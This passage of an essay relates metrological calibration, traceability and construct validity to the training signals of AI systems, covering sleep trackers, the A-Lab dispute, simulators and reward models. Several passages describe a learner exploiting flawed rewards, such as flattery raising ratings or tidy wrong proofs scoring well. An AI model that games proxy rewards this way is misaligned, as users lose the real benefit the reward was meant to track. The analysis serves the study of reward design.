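This technician treats the probe as a black box and fits a line without asking why the resistance rises. Tal contrasts black-box models with detailed models of an instrument's inner workings, and says the choice affects the calibration function and so the results. Suppose someone fits a longer cable that adds 0.385 ohms. Every reading is now one degree too high, and the technician can't detect the error from the fitted line. Someone who had modelled the circuit would know that the meter measures the cable along with the platinum, and could subtract the added resistance. The measuring current also warms the probe a little. Stirred water carries this heat away better than still air does, so a probe calibrated in a bath reads slightly high in a room. Engineers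 who train a model to predict people's ratings are also fitting a black box, and have the same reason to worry about conditions that differ from those of the fit.

Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, argues that calibrating consists of building models of a measurement process, deriving predictions from them and testing the predictions. On this view, a measurement result is a range of values that makes the models predict well and fit together. Tal also concludes that reference standards aren't strictly necessary for calibration, although they help to keep large networks of instruments coherent. Regnault's comparison of air thermometers with each other comes close to calibration without a standard. This is encouraging for designers of training signals, who have no standard essay to compare others against. They can still model what moves a rater's score and test the model, for instance by predicting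 how the score will change if an answer gets longer without adding anything.

In machine learning, "calibration" usually means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a weather model gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. The AI Standards Hub compares this with calibration in measurement and explains that frequencies from a validation data set serve as the measurement standard. A model can match those frequencies perfectly even if everyone who labelled the data set made the same mistake.

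### A chain with numbers

According to JCGM's entry on *metrological traceability*, a measurement result is traceable if it "can be related to a reference through a documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which contributes to the uncertainty. The reference may be a measurement standard, a suitable measurement procedure, or the definition of a unit as realised in practice.

Imagine that a system earns reward for keeping a greenhouse at 21 °C. A national laboratory's thermometer has a standard uncertainty of 0.01 °C, which means an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. Comparing the sensor maker's reference thermometer with it adds 0.03 °C, and using the sensor in the greenhouse adds 0.10 °C. If the three errors are independent, their squares add:

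√(0.01² + 0.03² + 0.10²) = √0.011 ≈ 0.105 °C.

Nearly all of this comes from the greenhouse, so a better national standard would make almost no difference.

Suppose the operator averages 100 readings. If the greenhouse error is random, its contribution falls by a factor of √100, from 0.10 to 0.01, and the total becomes

√(0.01² + 0.03² + 0.01²) = √0.0011 ≈ 0.033 °C.

The other two terms stay the same because every reading shares those errors. Even a million readings would only bring the total down to about 0.032.

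The operator may also be wrong about which errors are random. Perhaps the 0.10 combines a random part of 0.06 with an uncertainty of 0.08 about the effect of mounting the sensor near a heater, which is the same in every reading (0.06² + 0.08² = 0.10²). Averaging 100 readings then leaves an uncertainty of about 0.086 °C, but an operator who believed the whole term was random would still report 0.033. Repeated readings from the same spot wouldn't reveal the mistake, so someone would have to move the sensor or put a second one somewhere else.

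### What a traceable result leaves open

In this example the uncertainty is small enough to be useful, but traceability doesn't require that. *Metrological Traceability*, a guide by Possolo, Bruce and Watters from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that the definition puts no limit on the size of the uncertainty. A greenhouse temperature known only to within ten degrees could be traceable. The guide also insists that only results can be traceable, never instruments or laboratories. Sending a sensor to NIST doesn't make its later readings traceable unless the user documents how they were obtained and evaluates their uncertainty. By this standard, the bare number a training procedure receives isn't a traceable result, even if the sensor came with a certificate.

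A calibration also applies only to a particular quantity under particular conditions. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a micrometer, a gauge that closes on an object between two small faces. Calibrating one on large blocks with flat, parallel sides does not calibrate it for measuring balls, because the result for a ball depends on how flat and parallel the micrometer's own faces are, and measuring the blocks does not test that.

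Phillips and colleagues describe a harder problem with the diameter of a drilled hole. A micrometer measures the distance between two points, a coordinate measuring machine fits a circle to many points, and a plug gauge finds the largest cylinder that will go in. Real holes aren't perfectly round, so the three methods give different numbers, and more accurate instruments will not make them agree. They blame the disagreement on an incomplete definition of "diameter". So if careful measures of a tutoring program's helpfulness keep diverging, the designers may not have decided which of several quantities they want, and van Fraassen's drastic conclusion about the clocks need not follow.

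Conditions matter even for the best standards. NIST's calibration of a gauge block, a piece of metal of known length, is valid only at exactly 20 °C, which no laboratory can achieve. Anyone who uses the block to calibrate something else has to allow for the temperature difference, which is one reason uncertainty grows at every link.

### The clocks at the top

Every calibration chain ends somewhere, and for time it ends at the definition of the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in an undisturbed caesium-133 atom. No laboratory has an undisturbed atom. The best caesium clocks are fountains, which toss a cloud of cold atoms up through microwaves. Metrologists call them realisations of the second because they satisfy the definition approximately. Magnetic fields and heat radiation shift the atoms' frequency. Clocks also run faster at higher altitudes,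 as general relativity predicts, so a clock one kilometre above sea level gains about 9 nanoseconds a day on one at sea level. Physicists use models to estimate these effects and correct for them, so the result depends on the models as well as on the caesium.

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) is the legal time in most countries. NIST explains that it is based on atomic clocks around the world and on observations of the Earth's rotation, with an occasional leap second to keep it within one second of astronomical time. National laboratories send their clock data to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris, which calculates a weighted average and uses atomic fountain clocks to correct the average's rate.

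The weight of each clock depends on how predictably it has run compared with the ensemble. In a simplified version of the procedure, each clock's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its past deviation from the ensemble. Three clocks with deviations of 1, 1 and 3 nanoseconds get weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1/9, or about 47%, 47% and 5%. The weighting is circular, because the clocks that agreed with the last average have the most influence on the next one. If the first two agreed only because the same faulty air conditioning affected both, the rule would favour them over the third, which might have been right.

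Capping the weights stops one clock from dominating but does little about shared faults. The fountains are a better safeguard because their corrections come from physics rather than a record of agreement. Tal adds that metrologists test whether the uncertainties ascribed to different atomic clocks are compatible. If two clocks differ by far more than their stated uncertainties allow, someone has overlooked a source of error.

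The BIPM calculates UTC from reports, so no clock displays it exactly, including the clocks that help determine it. The bureau publishes each laboratory's deviation in a document called Circular T. The introduction to *Following the Path of the Martyrs* gives an example from 26 September 2024, when the clocks of the US Naval Observatory were 1.6 nanoseconds away from UTC.

### The kilogram after 2019

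Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder near Paris. If someone had scratched it, the mass in kilograms of everything else would have gone up. According to Possolo and colleagues, metrologists used the cylinder only once every fifty years, which made it hard to keep the BIPM's working standards traceable to it. Calibrating a mass much smaller than a kilogram also took many comparisons, each of which added uncertainty.

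The new definition fixes the Planck constant, h, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹. Other definitions fix the metre and the second, so only one size of kilogram makes this number correct. A laboratory can realise it with a Kibble balance, which works in two stages. In the first, a current I flows through a coil in a magnetic field and holds up a mass m against gravity. The upward force is kI, where k depends on the field and the coil, so mg = kI, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It is difficult to measure k directly. In the second stage, the operators move the coil through the field at speed v and measure the voltage it produces, U = kv. Combining the equations eliminates k:

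m = UI / (gv).

Quantum effects allow physicists to express UI as h multiplied by two frequencies and a known number, which ties the mass to the definition of the kilogram. But they still have to measure g at the balance and the coil's speed, and each of those measurements needs its own calibration chain. In a note to its definition of traceability, JCGM allows for this by recognizing that the chains sometimes form a branching network.

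Laboratories' realisations of the kilogram also differed enough after the redefinition that national institutes adopted a consensus value, based on comparisons, instead of each relying on its own. The definition is exact because people stipulated it, but anyone who buys a calibrated weight relies on approximate realisations of it and on comparisons among them.

So even the best chains end where coherentists would expect, in models and instruments that people keep checking against each other, rather than in a measurement that needs no support. That isn't a reason to distrust them, because a good chain still ensures that laboratories in Nairobi and Oslo mean the same thing by a kilogram, and lets them estimate roughly how far apart their results could be. Two companies that each report an average helpfulness of 4.2 usually have no assurance that their scores mean the same thing, or estimate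 of how far apart they could be.

### Beyond the calibrated range

A new gauge often has to measure values beyond the range of any older one. The physicist Percy Bridgman produced higher pressures than anyone had before. He could compare a new gauge with an old one at pressures that both could handle, but above that range he had to assume that no new error would appear.

New errors do appear, such as hysteresis in gauges that rely on a bending spring. At the same pressure, these gauges read differently depending on whether the pressure has been rising or falling. The effect can be negligible at low pressures and serious at high ones, so comparisons in the shared range may not reveal it.

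Jalloh uses Bridgman's work to criticise Tal's account. For Tal, calibrating one instrument against another requires assuming that both measure the same quantity, correcting for systematic errors, and finding agreement within the stated accuracy. Tal holds that none of these can be justified independently of the others. Whether two gauges agree depends on the corrections, and making the corrections requires assuming that the gauges measure the same thing, so agreement can't be independent evidence that they do.

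Jalloh looks for evidence outside this circle in dimensional analysis. Both sides of a correct physical equation must have the same dimensions, which in mechanics are combinations of mass M, length L and time T. Pressure is force divided by area, with dimensions

(ML/T²) / L² = M/(LT²).

A column of mercury gives the pressure as its height times its density times the acceleration due to gravity, with dimensions

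L × (M/L³) × (L/T²) = M/(LT²).

These match. If they hadn't, that formula couldn't have been a formula for pressure, however well the readings agreed with another gauge's. The check doesn't depend on how either instrument works in detail. Jalloh calls this "grounded-coherentism", the view that measurements may support each other in a circle, provided that something outside the circle supports part of it.

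Bridgman's own use of dimensions was less direct. One of his gauges used mercury in a glass capillary. The mercury's electrical resistance falls as pressure rises. At first he had only formulas fitted to data, and he warned that they were doubtful far beyond the range he had tested. Pressure also squeezed the glass, so he had to separate that effect from the change in the mercury's conductivity. This led him to study compressibility, the fraction by which a material's volume shrinks per unit of pressure.

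In 1923 Bridgman considered a theory of crystals in which the important quantities were the distance between atoms, δ, and the charge on the electron, e. In his system, e² has dimensions ML³/T², so δ⁴/e² has dimensions LT²/M, the same as compressibility. Two quantities don't normally combine to give the dimensions of an arbitrary third, so he took the match as evidence for the theory.

Jalloh's argument shows that the common-quantity assumption can be tested externally, but it does less to resolve the worry about extended ranges. Jalloh accepts that matching dimensions are necessary but not sufficient. Energy and torque are different quantities with the same dimensions, and a spring gauge with severe hysteresis gives wrong values that still have the dimensions of pressure. Jalloh also accepts that the method may fail when something like a phase transition occurs at a new scale. Bridgman could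 extend his range mainly because he had worked out how else pressure affected his apparatus. Dimensional analysis then let him check the theory behind some of his corrections for those effects.

Ratings and pass marks don't have physical dimensions, and Jalloh says that sciences without a system of dimensions will need other support. Training makes this need more pressing, because raters' scores that matched experts' verdicts on a model's early answers may not match them on the very different answers it gives months later. For physical instruments, Phillips and colleagues require a new uncertainty estimate whenever the conditions of use fall outside those of the calibration, which they say always increases the uncertainty. An audit of later answers could check whether raters' scores still match experts' verdicts.

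### Reference standards for training signals

A reference can be something other than a physical unit. Possolo and colleagues discuss a technician who finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white cells in a blood sample. Another smear from the same person would probably give a different count, so the technician might report 63 give or take 8. The result also depends on what counts as a neutrophil, so the laboratory needs varied reference images and a description of the identifying features. The reference for the Mohs scale of mineral hardness is a set of ten minerals, and people place a specimen on the scale by finding out which of them it scratches. For laboratory medicine, *What metrological traceability is and what it is not* (Theodorsson, 2022) accepts the certified value of a reference material as the end of a chain.

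People can be calibrated too. *Calibration* (Soler, Wieber and colleagues, 2013) includes the example of scientists who may read the same instrument differently. A company could likewise have its raters score a set of reference answers and record how far each rater's scores depart from the agreed ones. The table lists a possible reference for each source of training signals, and the link that designers seem to leave out most often.

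| Signal | Possible reference standard | Link that is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | A realisation of the unit, such as a national laboratory's thermometer | From the physical quantity to the target, for instance from hours of sleep to health |
| Human label | Reference answers, with values that experts settled by a stated procedure | From the rater to any reference other than more raters |
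| Verifier's verdict | Answers whose correctness someone has established independently | From passing the check to doing the task the designers had in mind |
| Outcome record | An agreed definition of the event and an independent count of cases | From the recorded event to the system's own contribution |

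## Is a sensor reading a direct report from the world?

Sensors are the best candidates for grounded signals because a physical effect produces their readings, regardless of what anyone thinks of the result. A learner can get a higher rating from a person through flattery, but it can't change a thermometer reading that way. However, several steps separate the physical effect from the number that a training procedure uses, and each can introduce errors.

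### From a pulse to an hour of sleep

A sleep-tracking wristband shines light into the skin, and a detector picks up what comes back. Blood absorbs some of the light, so the detector's current changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through the wrist. A second sensor, an accelerometer, produces an electrical signal when the wrist moves. Both sensors turn a physical effect into an electrical signal, a first step that engineers call transduction. This step can introduce errors before any software runs. Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, note that movement, skin pigmentation, tissue thickness, ambient light and temperature can affect the light sensor.

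Software then tries to correct the signal by removing the influences its designers know about. Suppose the detector records 15 peaks in 15 seconds, which makes 60 beats a minute. If a twitch of the hand caused one of the peaks, the true rate is 56. A weak filter lets twitches through, but a stronger one may also remove real heartbeats. A filter for movement won't help if a loose strap lets in light from a bedside lamp.

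Even with a perfectly accurate pulse rate, measuring sleep takes a third step, interpretation. An algorithm uses pulse and movement to classify each short stretch of the night as sleep or wakefulness, then adds up the sleep. It relies on regularities, such as the drop in heart rate when people fall asleep, but it can mistake quiet wakefulness for sleep and restless sleep for wakefulness. According to *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety*, proprietary algorithms usually do this work on a remote server. A designer who uses the resulting figure as a reward therefore can't inspect the algorithm, and a software update could change the reward even if the sensor and the sleeper stay the same.

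### How far out the hours can be

Schyvens and colleagues had 62 adults spend a night in a sleep laboratory at Antwerp University Hospital, each wearing two to four of six commercial trackers. Electrodes recorded the sleepers' brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone (polysomnography), and a technician used the recordings to classify each 30-second stretch of the night. The table compares the trackers' total sleep times with the technician's, in minutes.

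| Tracker | Nights compared | Average error | Average size of error, ignoring direction | Estimated range for 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitbit Sense | 37 | +6 | 35 | −125 to +137 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | 39 | +11 | 31 | −70 to +93 |
| Whoop 4.0 | 40 | +24 | 50 | −101 to +150 |
| Withings Scanwatch | 41 | +40 | 61 | −93 to +172 |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | 25 | +38 | 54 | −83 to +160 |
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 20 | +20 | 28 | −38 to +78 |

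The Fitbit Sense had the smallest average error only because its large overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. On a single night, it could be off by two hours.

All six trackers were much better at recognising sleep than wakefulness. They correctly classified more than 90% of the time people were asleep, but only 29% to 52% of the time they were awake. To see what this does to a reward, suppose a tracker counts 95% of time asleep as sleep, and also 60% of time awake in bed. Its reading is then

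0.95 × S + 0.60 × W,

where S is the minutes asleep and W the minutes awake. Someone who sleeps for 420 minutes and lies awake for 60 gets a reading of 399 + 36 = 435. If they go to bed an hour earlier and spend that hour awake, the reading rises to 471, although they have slept no longer. Training on this number would reinforce advice to go to bed early even when it did nothing for anyone's sleep.

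Some devices do better. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that the third-generation Oura ring correctly classifies 73% to 75% of waking time. At that rate, the extra hour awake in bed would add only about 16 minutes of recorded sleep.

The trackers also had missing or incomplete records for 18 of the 43 people who wore the Garmin and 15 of the 35 who wore the Apple Watch. If restless nights are more likely to go missing, a training procedure that skips the gaps will learn from a sample with too few of them.

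The best available check on the sensors in this study was itself a kind of human label, because a technician interpreted each polysomnography recording by applying agreed rules. The same technician scored every recording to keep differences between scorers out of the comparison, so the study can't show how much a second technician would have changed the errors. Polysomnography is still far better evidence of sleep than a wristband, because it records the brain.

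### The A-Lab dispute

Better hardware doesn't remove the problem of interpretation, as chemists found when they argued over a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called the A-Lab. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how its robots mixed powders, heated them and examined the products with X-rays. The atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced planes. X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from planes a distance d apart only at angles θ that satisfy Bragg's law,

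nλ = 2d sin θ,

where n is a whole number. A detector records how much radiation arrives at each angle, and the peaks reveal the spacings.

The A-Lab used machine-learning models trained on known crystal structures to estimate from the peaks which compounds each powder contained and in what proportions. It had no experimental patterns for its targets, so it simulated them from computed structures. A program then checked the models' estimates by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until the calculated pattern fits the recorded one as closely as possible. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab moved on. Otherwise an algorithm proposed another recipe.

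The A-Lab team reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon wrote on X of "very serious problems" with the paper, then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton to examine it in full, according to Chemistry World. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented their results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 syntheses classed as full successes. In 18, the model fitted the X-ray pattern very badly, often missing strong peaks. In 24, the team claimed a crystal with its metal atoms in a particular order but had no evidence of that order, and chemists already knew a disordered version.

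One of the 24 was Mg₃NiO₄. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel each have their own places, which should produce an extra peak near 21°. The peak was missing. Leeman and colleagues thought the powder was a familiar material in which the two metals share the same places at random, and they checked this against the width of the crystal's repeating unit. The width is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide, 4.1718 in nickel oxide and 4.2031 in the A-Lab's sample. If it changes in proportion to the composition, the nickel share is

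(4.214 − 4.2031) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26,

or about a quarter, as the formula Mg₃NiO₄ requires. The robots had therefore combined the metals in the right proportions, and the X-ray instrument had measured the spacing well. The mistake was in the claim about where the atoms were.

In other cases, a more careful reading of the X-ray patterns might not have helped. One target contained tin and antimony, which scatter X-rays almost equally, so its ordered and disordered crystals have nearly identical patterns. Chemists would need another technique to tell them apart. Leeman and colleagues also criticised the A-Lab for looking for signs of its target without also checking whether known compounds could explain the same pattern.

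Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, the original team, re-examined the patterns by hand in *Author Correction* (2026). They upheld 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive from X-rays alone. They dropped one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, and explained that "new" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily to science. The amended paper counts a partially disordered version of a target as a success.

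That is less conclusive than it seems, because the two groups judged the same X-ray patterns against different goals. If the goal is a powder that contains the target or a partly disordered version of it, the manual analysis supports most of the A-Lab's conclusions. If the goal is a compound nobody has made before, no X-ray pattern could be enough, because novelty depends on what other chemists have already reported and isn't a physical property of the powder.

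The mistake has also turned up elsewhere. Microsoft presented TaCr₂O₆ as a novel compound predicted by its MatterGen model, but Juelsholt's *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* argues that the synthesised material was a known disordered compound from MatterGen's own training data. Newer software for reading X-ray patterns is more cautious. *Dara* (2025) considers several hypotheses about what a sample contains, and *AutoXRD* (2026) presents its system as support for expert review, not a replacement for it.

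### Laboratories in the loop

Periodic Labs, a start-up, plans to train AI models on experiments much like the A-Lab's. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* quotes the company as saying that "nature is our RL environment", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. The A-Lab's experience suggests that such experiments can leave it unclear whether a prediction was right. *Investing in Periodic Labs*, by a16z, one of the company's investors, claims instead that after you predict a material's properties and synthesise it, "you know definitively whether you were right". King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, makes the more defensible claim that nature is honest, in the sense that the physical world isn't trying to deceive the experimenter. He adds that observations may be noisy and scientific models incomplete.

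In two detailed examples from 2026, researchers used laboratory measurements to steer a model without retraining it. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 design recipes for producing protein without living cells. Robots tested 29,527 recipes in six months, and GPT-5 used the results of each round to design the next.

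The signal came from a protein that glows green. Each plate of tiny wells also held purified samples of this protein, which software used to fit a curve from brightness to grams per litre for that plate. If the instrument's lamp dimmed, the reference samples would look dimmer too, and the curve would correct for the change. Each recipe also ran in four separate wells. At first, the standard deviation of the four results could exceed 40% of their average. GPT-5 noted this, and after the staff changed some stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, the median standard deviation fell to 17% of the average.

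All this calibration made the number a good measure of how much protein was in a well. But the team's main cost comparison used larger tubes, where the reactions probably get more oxygen. One recipe yielded 0.29 ± 0.01 grams per litre in the wells and 3.04 ± 0.30 in the tubes. Another yielded 0.53 ± 0.07 in the wells, almost twice as much as the first, but 2.75 ± 0.27 in the tubes, which was apparently no improvement. Smith and colleagues dealt with this by retesting promising recipes in larger vessels. The cheapest recipe produced protein at $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous best.

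Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that a badly chosen experiment and a badly executed one both lower a single reward, so a learner can't tell from the reward whether to fix the choice or the execution.

Checking each step separately helps identify the cause of an error. In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a robot arm and ordinary laboratory instruments. After each step, the agent records its assessment of what the step achieved and only then reads the instrument that can confirm it. The balance readings showed that about 0.8 grams of liquid kept arriving after the agent stopped pouring, so it stored a rule to stop about 0.8 grams short of the target. The final weight alone would have shown the excess but not its cause.

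The agent also measured how well two gels conduct electricity, each in a dish with copper electrodes. The electrodes affect the resistance, so the researchers first filled each dish with salt water of known conductivity (0.1 siemens per metre, ±1%). Multiplying that conductivity by the salt water's resistance gives a constant for the dish, and dividing the constant by a gel's resistance gives the gel's conductivity. The gels' resistances, 142.3 and 115.8 ohms, differ by 23%, but their conductivities, 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, differ by 58% because the two dishes had different constants. A reward based on raw resistance would have depended on the dish as well as the gel.

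### Can a simulator measure anything?

Physical experiments are slow, so designers often use simulators. Silver and Sutton's own example of a grounded reward for materials was the strength a simulator returns. If measurement depends so heavily on models, perhaps a simulator is just an instrument that relies on modelling unusually heavily.

The philosopher Margaret Morrison argued in 2009 that some computer simulations do count as measurements. A pendulum shows the appeal of the idea. Physicists can use one to measure the acceleration due to gravity, g, from its length L and period T:

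g = 4π²L/T².

This formula assumes small swings. If a pendulum swings 20° to each side, its period is about 0.76% longer than the formula predicts, and the formula gives 9.66 m/s² when the true value is 9.81. Physicists need a model of large swings to correct the error, and more models to allow for the air and the weight of the string. Much of the result's accuracy comes from these models, and Morrison holds that a simulation can do the same job. Isaac calls this view an extreme interpretation of the model-based account.

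Wendy Parker took a more qualified position in 2017. For Parker, a simulation doesn't measure anything by itself, but it can be part of a measuring process that also includes observations, as in weather forecasting. Suppose a simulation puts the temperature in a town at 15 ± 2 °C and a thermometer there reads 18 ± 1 °C. If forecasters weight each value by the inverse square of its uncertainty, they get

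(15 × ¼ + 18 × 1) / (¼ + 1) = 17.4 °C.

This can count as a measurement of the town's temperature because the air in the town affected one of the inputs.

The main objection to Morrison is that a simulator adds no new contact with the object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers agree measurement involves interacting with a concrete system. If gravity were weaker, the pendulum would swing more slowly, even if the physicist's model was wrong. If a real alloy turned out weaker than expected, the simulator would keep returning the same strength until someone changed its inputs or equations. Morrison's defenders could point out that those equations and constants often come from earlier experiments, but those experiments were on other samples, and a learner searching for new materials will propose ones nobody has tested. Parker's position handles this better, because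 it makes the status of a simulated number depend on which observations went into it.

### From the instrument to the goal

The A-Lab's failures show what new contact with the world can add. Calculations had predicted that a compound called La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would be stable, but every attempt to make it produced LaMnO₃ instead. The same calculations rated LaMnO₃ as highly unstable, although chemists have often made it. A learner rewarded for predicted stability would have kept scoring well for La₅Mn₅O₁₆, however many syntheses failed. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a similar case in robotics, where a four-legged robot had a forward speed of 0.0 metres per second in the real world after its designers had a language model write its reward and refined that reward only in simulation.

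A simulated strength is therefore grounded for the simulated material, which may be all a designer needs. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, gives an AI system mock instruments in virtual worlds and states that these aren't real laboratories. Someone who wants a stronger real material also needs to check the simulator's predictions with a testing machine. If a bar with a cross-section of 10 mm² breaks at 5,000 newtons, its strength is 500 megapascals. Suppose the simulator had predicted 600 and had overestimated similar bars by about as much. Designers could then correct its figures for that family of materials and state the remaining uncertainty, but they would need to test new bars for a different family.

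The testing machine measures the force on one bar on one day. An aircraft manufacturer wants parts that survive decades of vibration and corrosion, and a high breaking strength doesn't guarantee that. A sensor is usually grounded for some physical quantity close to the instrument, such as movement and blood flow at the wrist for a wristband, or the light coming from a well for a fluorescence reader. To use it as a reward for anything further away, designers also need evidence, from a source other than the sensor, that the goal improves when the quantity does, including when a learner is changing the quantity.

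## What do human labels measure?

People still supply many training signals, because no sensor measures whether an explanation is clear or a letter of condolence is kind. We can treat a rater who compares two answers as an instrument, and the rater's click on one of them as its indication. To infer from the click that the chosen answer is more helpful, we need a model of what makes raters click.

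### From clicks to a reward

Engineers call the model that they train to predict people's labels a reward model. It is usually a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, and engineers fit it to a set of comparisons that raters have made. The standard recipe uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

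P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the network gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater picks A. Fitting adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Each pick of A widens the gap between the scores and each pick of B narrows it, and these effects balance when raters pick A 73% of the time.

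Only the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers matters. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, so they can't show whether either answer is good. A gap of 1 means that 73% of raters choose the higher-scoring answer, whatever their reasons. If 95% of raters prefer an answer to a copy with a typo in the first line, the gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Now suppose one answer gives the right dose of a medicine and another gives a dangerous one. If one rater in five knows the right dose and the rest guess, 60% will choose the right answer, and the gap is ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.4. The reward model would then penalise the typo about seven times as heavily as the dangerous dose.

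The formula also assumes that a single score per answer explains every comparison, which designers can test. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each gap in score is about 1, so A and C are about 2 apart and 88% of raters should prefer A to C. If only 60% do, raters are probably judging different pairs by different qualities. Isaac requires the distances between measured values to be meaningful. Bradley–Terry scores can meet that requirement only if they pass tests like this one, and even then the distances reflect how reliably raters choose one answer over another.

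### What a click might reflect

Suppose a pupil asks a tutoring program whether *la problema es grave* is correct Spanish. It isn't, because *problema* is masculine despite its ending. A rater compares two answers, a warm note that the sentence is perfect and a curt correction to *el problema*, and chooses the warm one.

The click might reflect what the rater prefers, since someone can know the grammar and still enjoy the kinder answer. It might also reflect what the rater believes is correct, if the rater wrongly thinks that all nouns ending in -a are feminine. Designers who wanted to know which answer is correct would then draw the wrong conclusion from the click. If they wanted to know what would benefit the pupil, they may have needed to offer a third answer, such as a hint that lets the pupil find the mistake.

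The training data record the same click whatever the rater's reason for choosing an answer. Warmth is a confounding factor if the labels are meant to measure correctness, but part of the target if they are meant to measure what raters like. Telling raters to choose the more accurate answer helps control for warmth, but it doesn't help them judge a Spanish answer if they can't read Spanish.

### Construct validity

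Psychologists faced this problem with tests for traits such as anxiety, because they had nothing clearly better to check the tests against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such a trait a construct, meaning a postulated attribute that test performance is supposed to reflect. They propose testing the interpretation of a score the way scientists test a theory.

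In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. That pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws behind such predictions a nomological network, and they require some of the laws to involve things people can observe.

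Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied these ideas to computing. They argue that computer systems often depend on constructs, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, that designers can only infer from other data. They think many harms come from a mismatch between the construct and how designers measure it. Designers who applied this approach to a helpfulness label would ask whether the raters' guidelines leave out any part of helpfulness. They would also check whether the scores agree with other evidence, such as whether users finish the task they asked about, and whether adding a little flattery to a response raises its score.

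Cronbach and Meehl also repeat the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's point that the effects of coaching can show whether a test is valid. The test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' intellectual work in school as well as their scores, but a poor one if coaching improves only the scores. Reinforcement learning coaches a model to earn more reward, so the equivalent check is whether users are better off when the reward goes up.

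Borsboom argues in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* that psychologists have made validity far too complicated. He considers a test valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Gathering correlations is part of validation, the activity of finding out whether a test is valid, and he thinks people have confused validation with validity.

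Under Borsboom's definition, labels measure correctness only if differences in correctness cause differences in the labels. Suppose raters can't follow mathematical proofs but like tidy ones, and most of the tidy proofs they see happen to be right. Their ratings will correlate with correctness, and a validation study on those proofs could find strong agreement. But the raters would have given a wrong proof with the same layout the same rating, so their ratings don't measure correctness. Training on them rewards tidiness, and the correlation disappears once the policy writes tidy proofs that are wrong.

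Borsboom's definition of validity is too permissive for designers to rely on alone. If correctness affects the clicks slightly and flattery affects them a lot, the labels are valid for both. Designers also need to know how well a test measures something, which Borsboom leaves to technical psychometrics. And if there is no single quantity called helpfulness, as applying van Fraassen's demand for concordance might reveal, Borsboom would say that the question of validity doesn't arise.

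### A scale for nothing

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, defend Cronbach and Meehl's approach in principle, comparing it to the coherentism of Chang, van Fraassen and Tal, but they object to how it is practiced, which they call "theory avoidant". Researchers who study well-being run many statistical tests on their questionnaires but pay little attention to philosophical work on what well-being is.

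For example, one popular questionnaire has five items about satisfaction with life. Its developers found that a single factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the answers, and that the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois correlated 0.43 with ratings from a long interview. That correlation is adequate by the standards of the field, but it means that one measure accounts for only about 18% of the variance in the other.

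Alexandrova and Haybron point out that two measures can both pass such tests and still conflict. People's ratings of their lives track material prosperity more closely, while their reports of their feelings are more closely related to having friends to count on and being treated with respect. Either pattern is plausible for a measure of well-being, so the correlations can't show which measure is better. Choosing between them requires an argument about what well-being is.

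*A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes a 2017 study in which Maul took a questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai". The answers of 400 people were highly consistent (an alpha of 0.91, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1), and two factors explained 99% of the variance that the items shared. People tend to answer near-identical questions alike however they interpret them, so a company can't infer from consistent scores that its raters share an idea of helpfulness, or have one at all.

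### How often the labels are wrong

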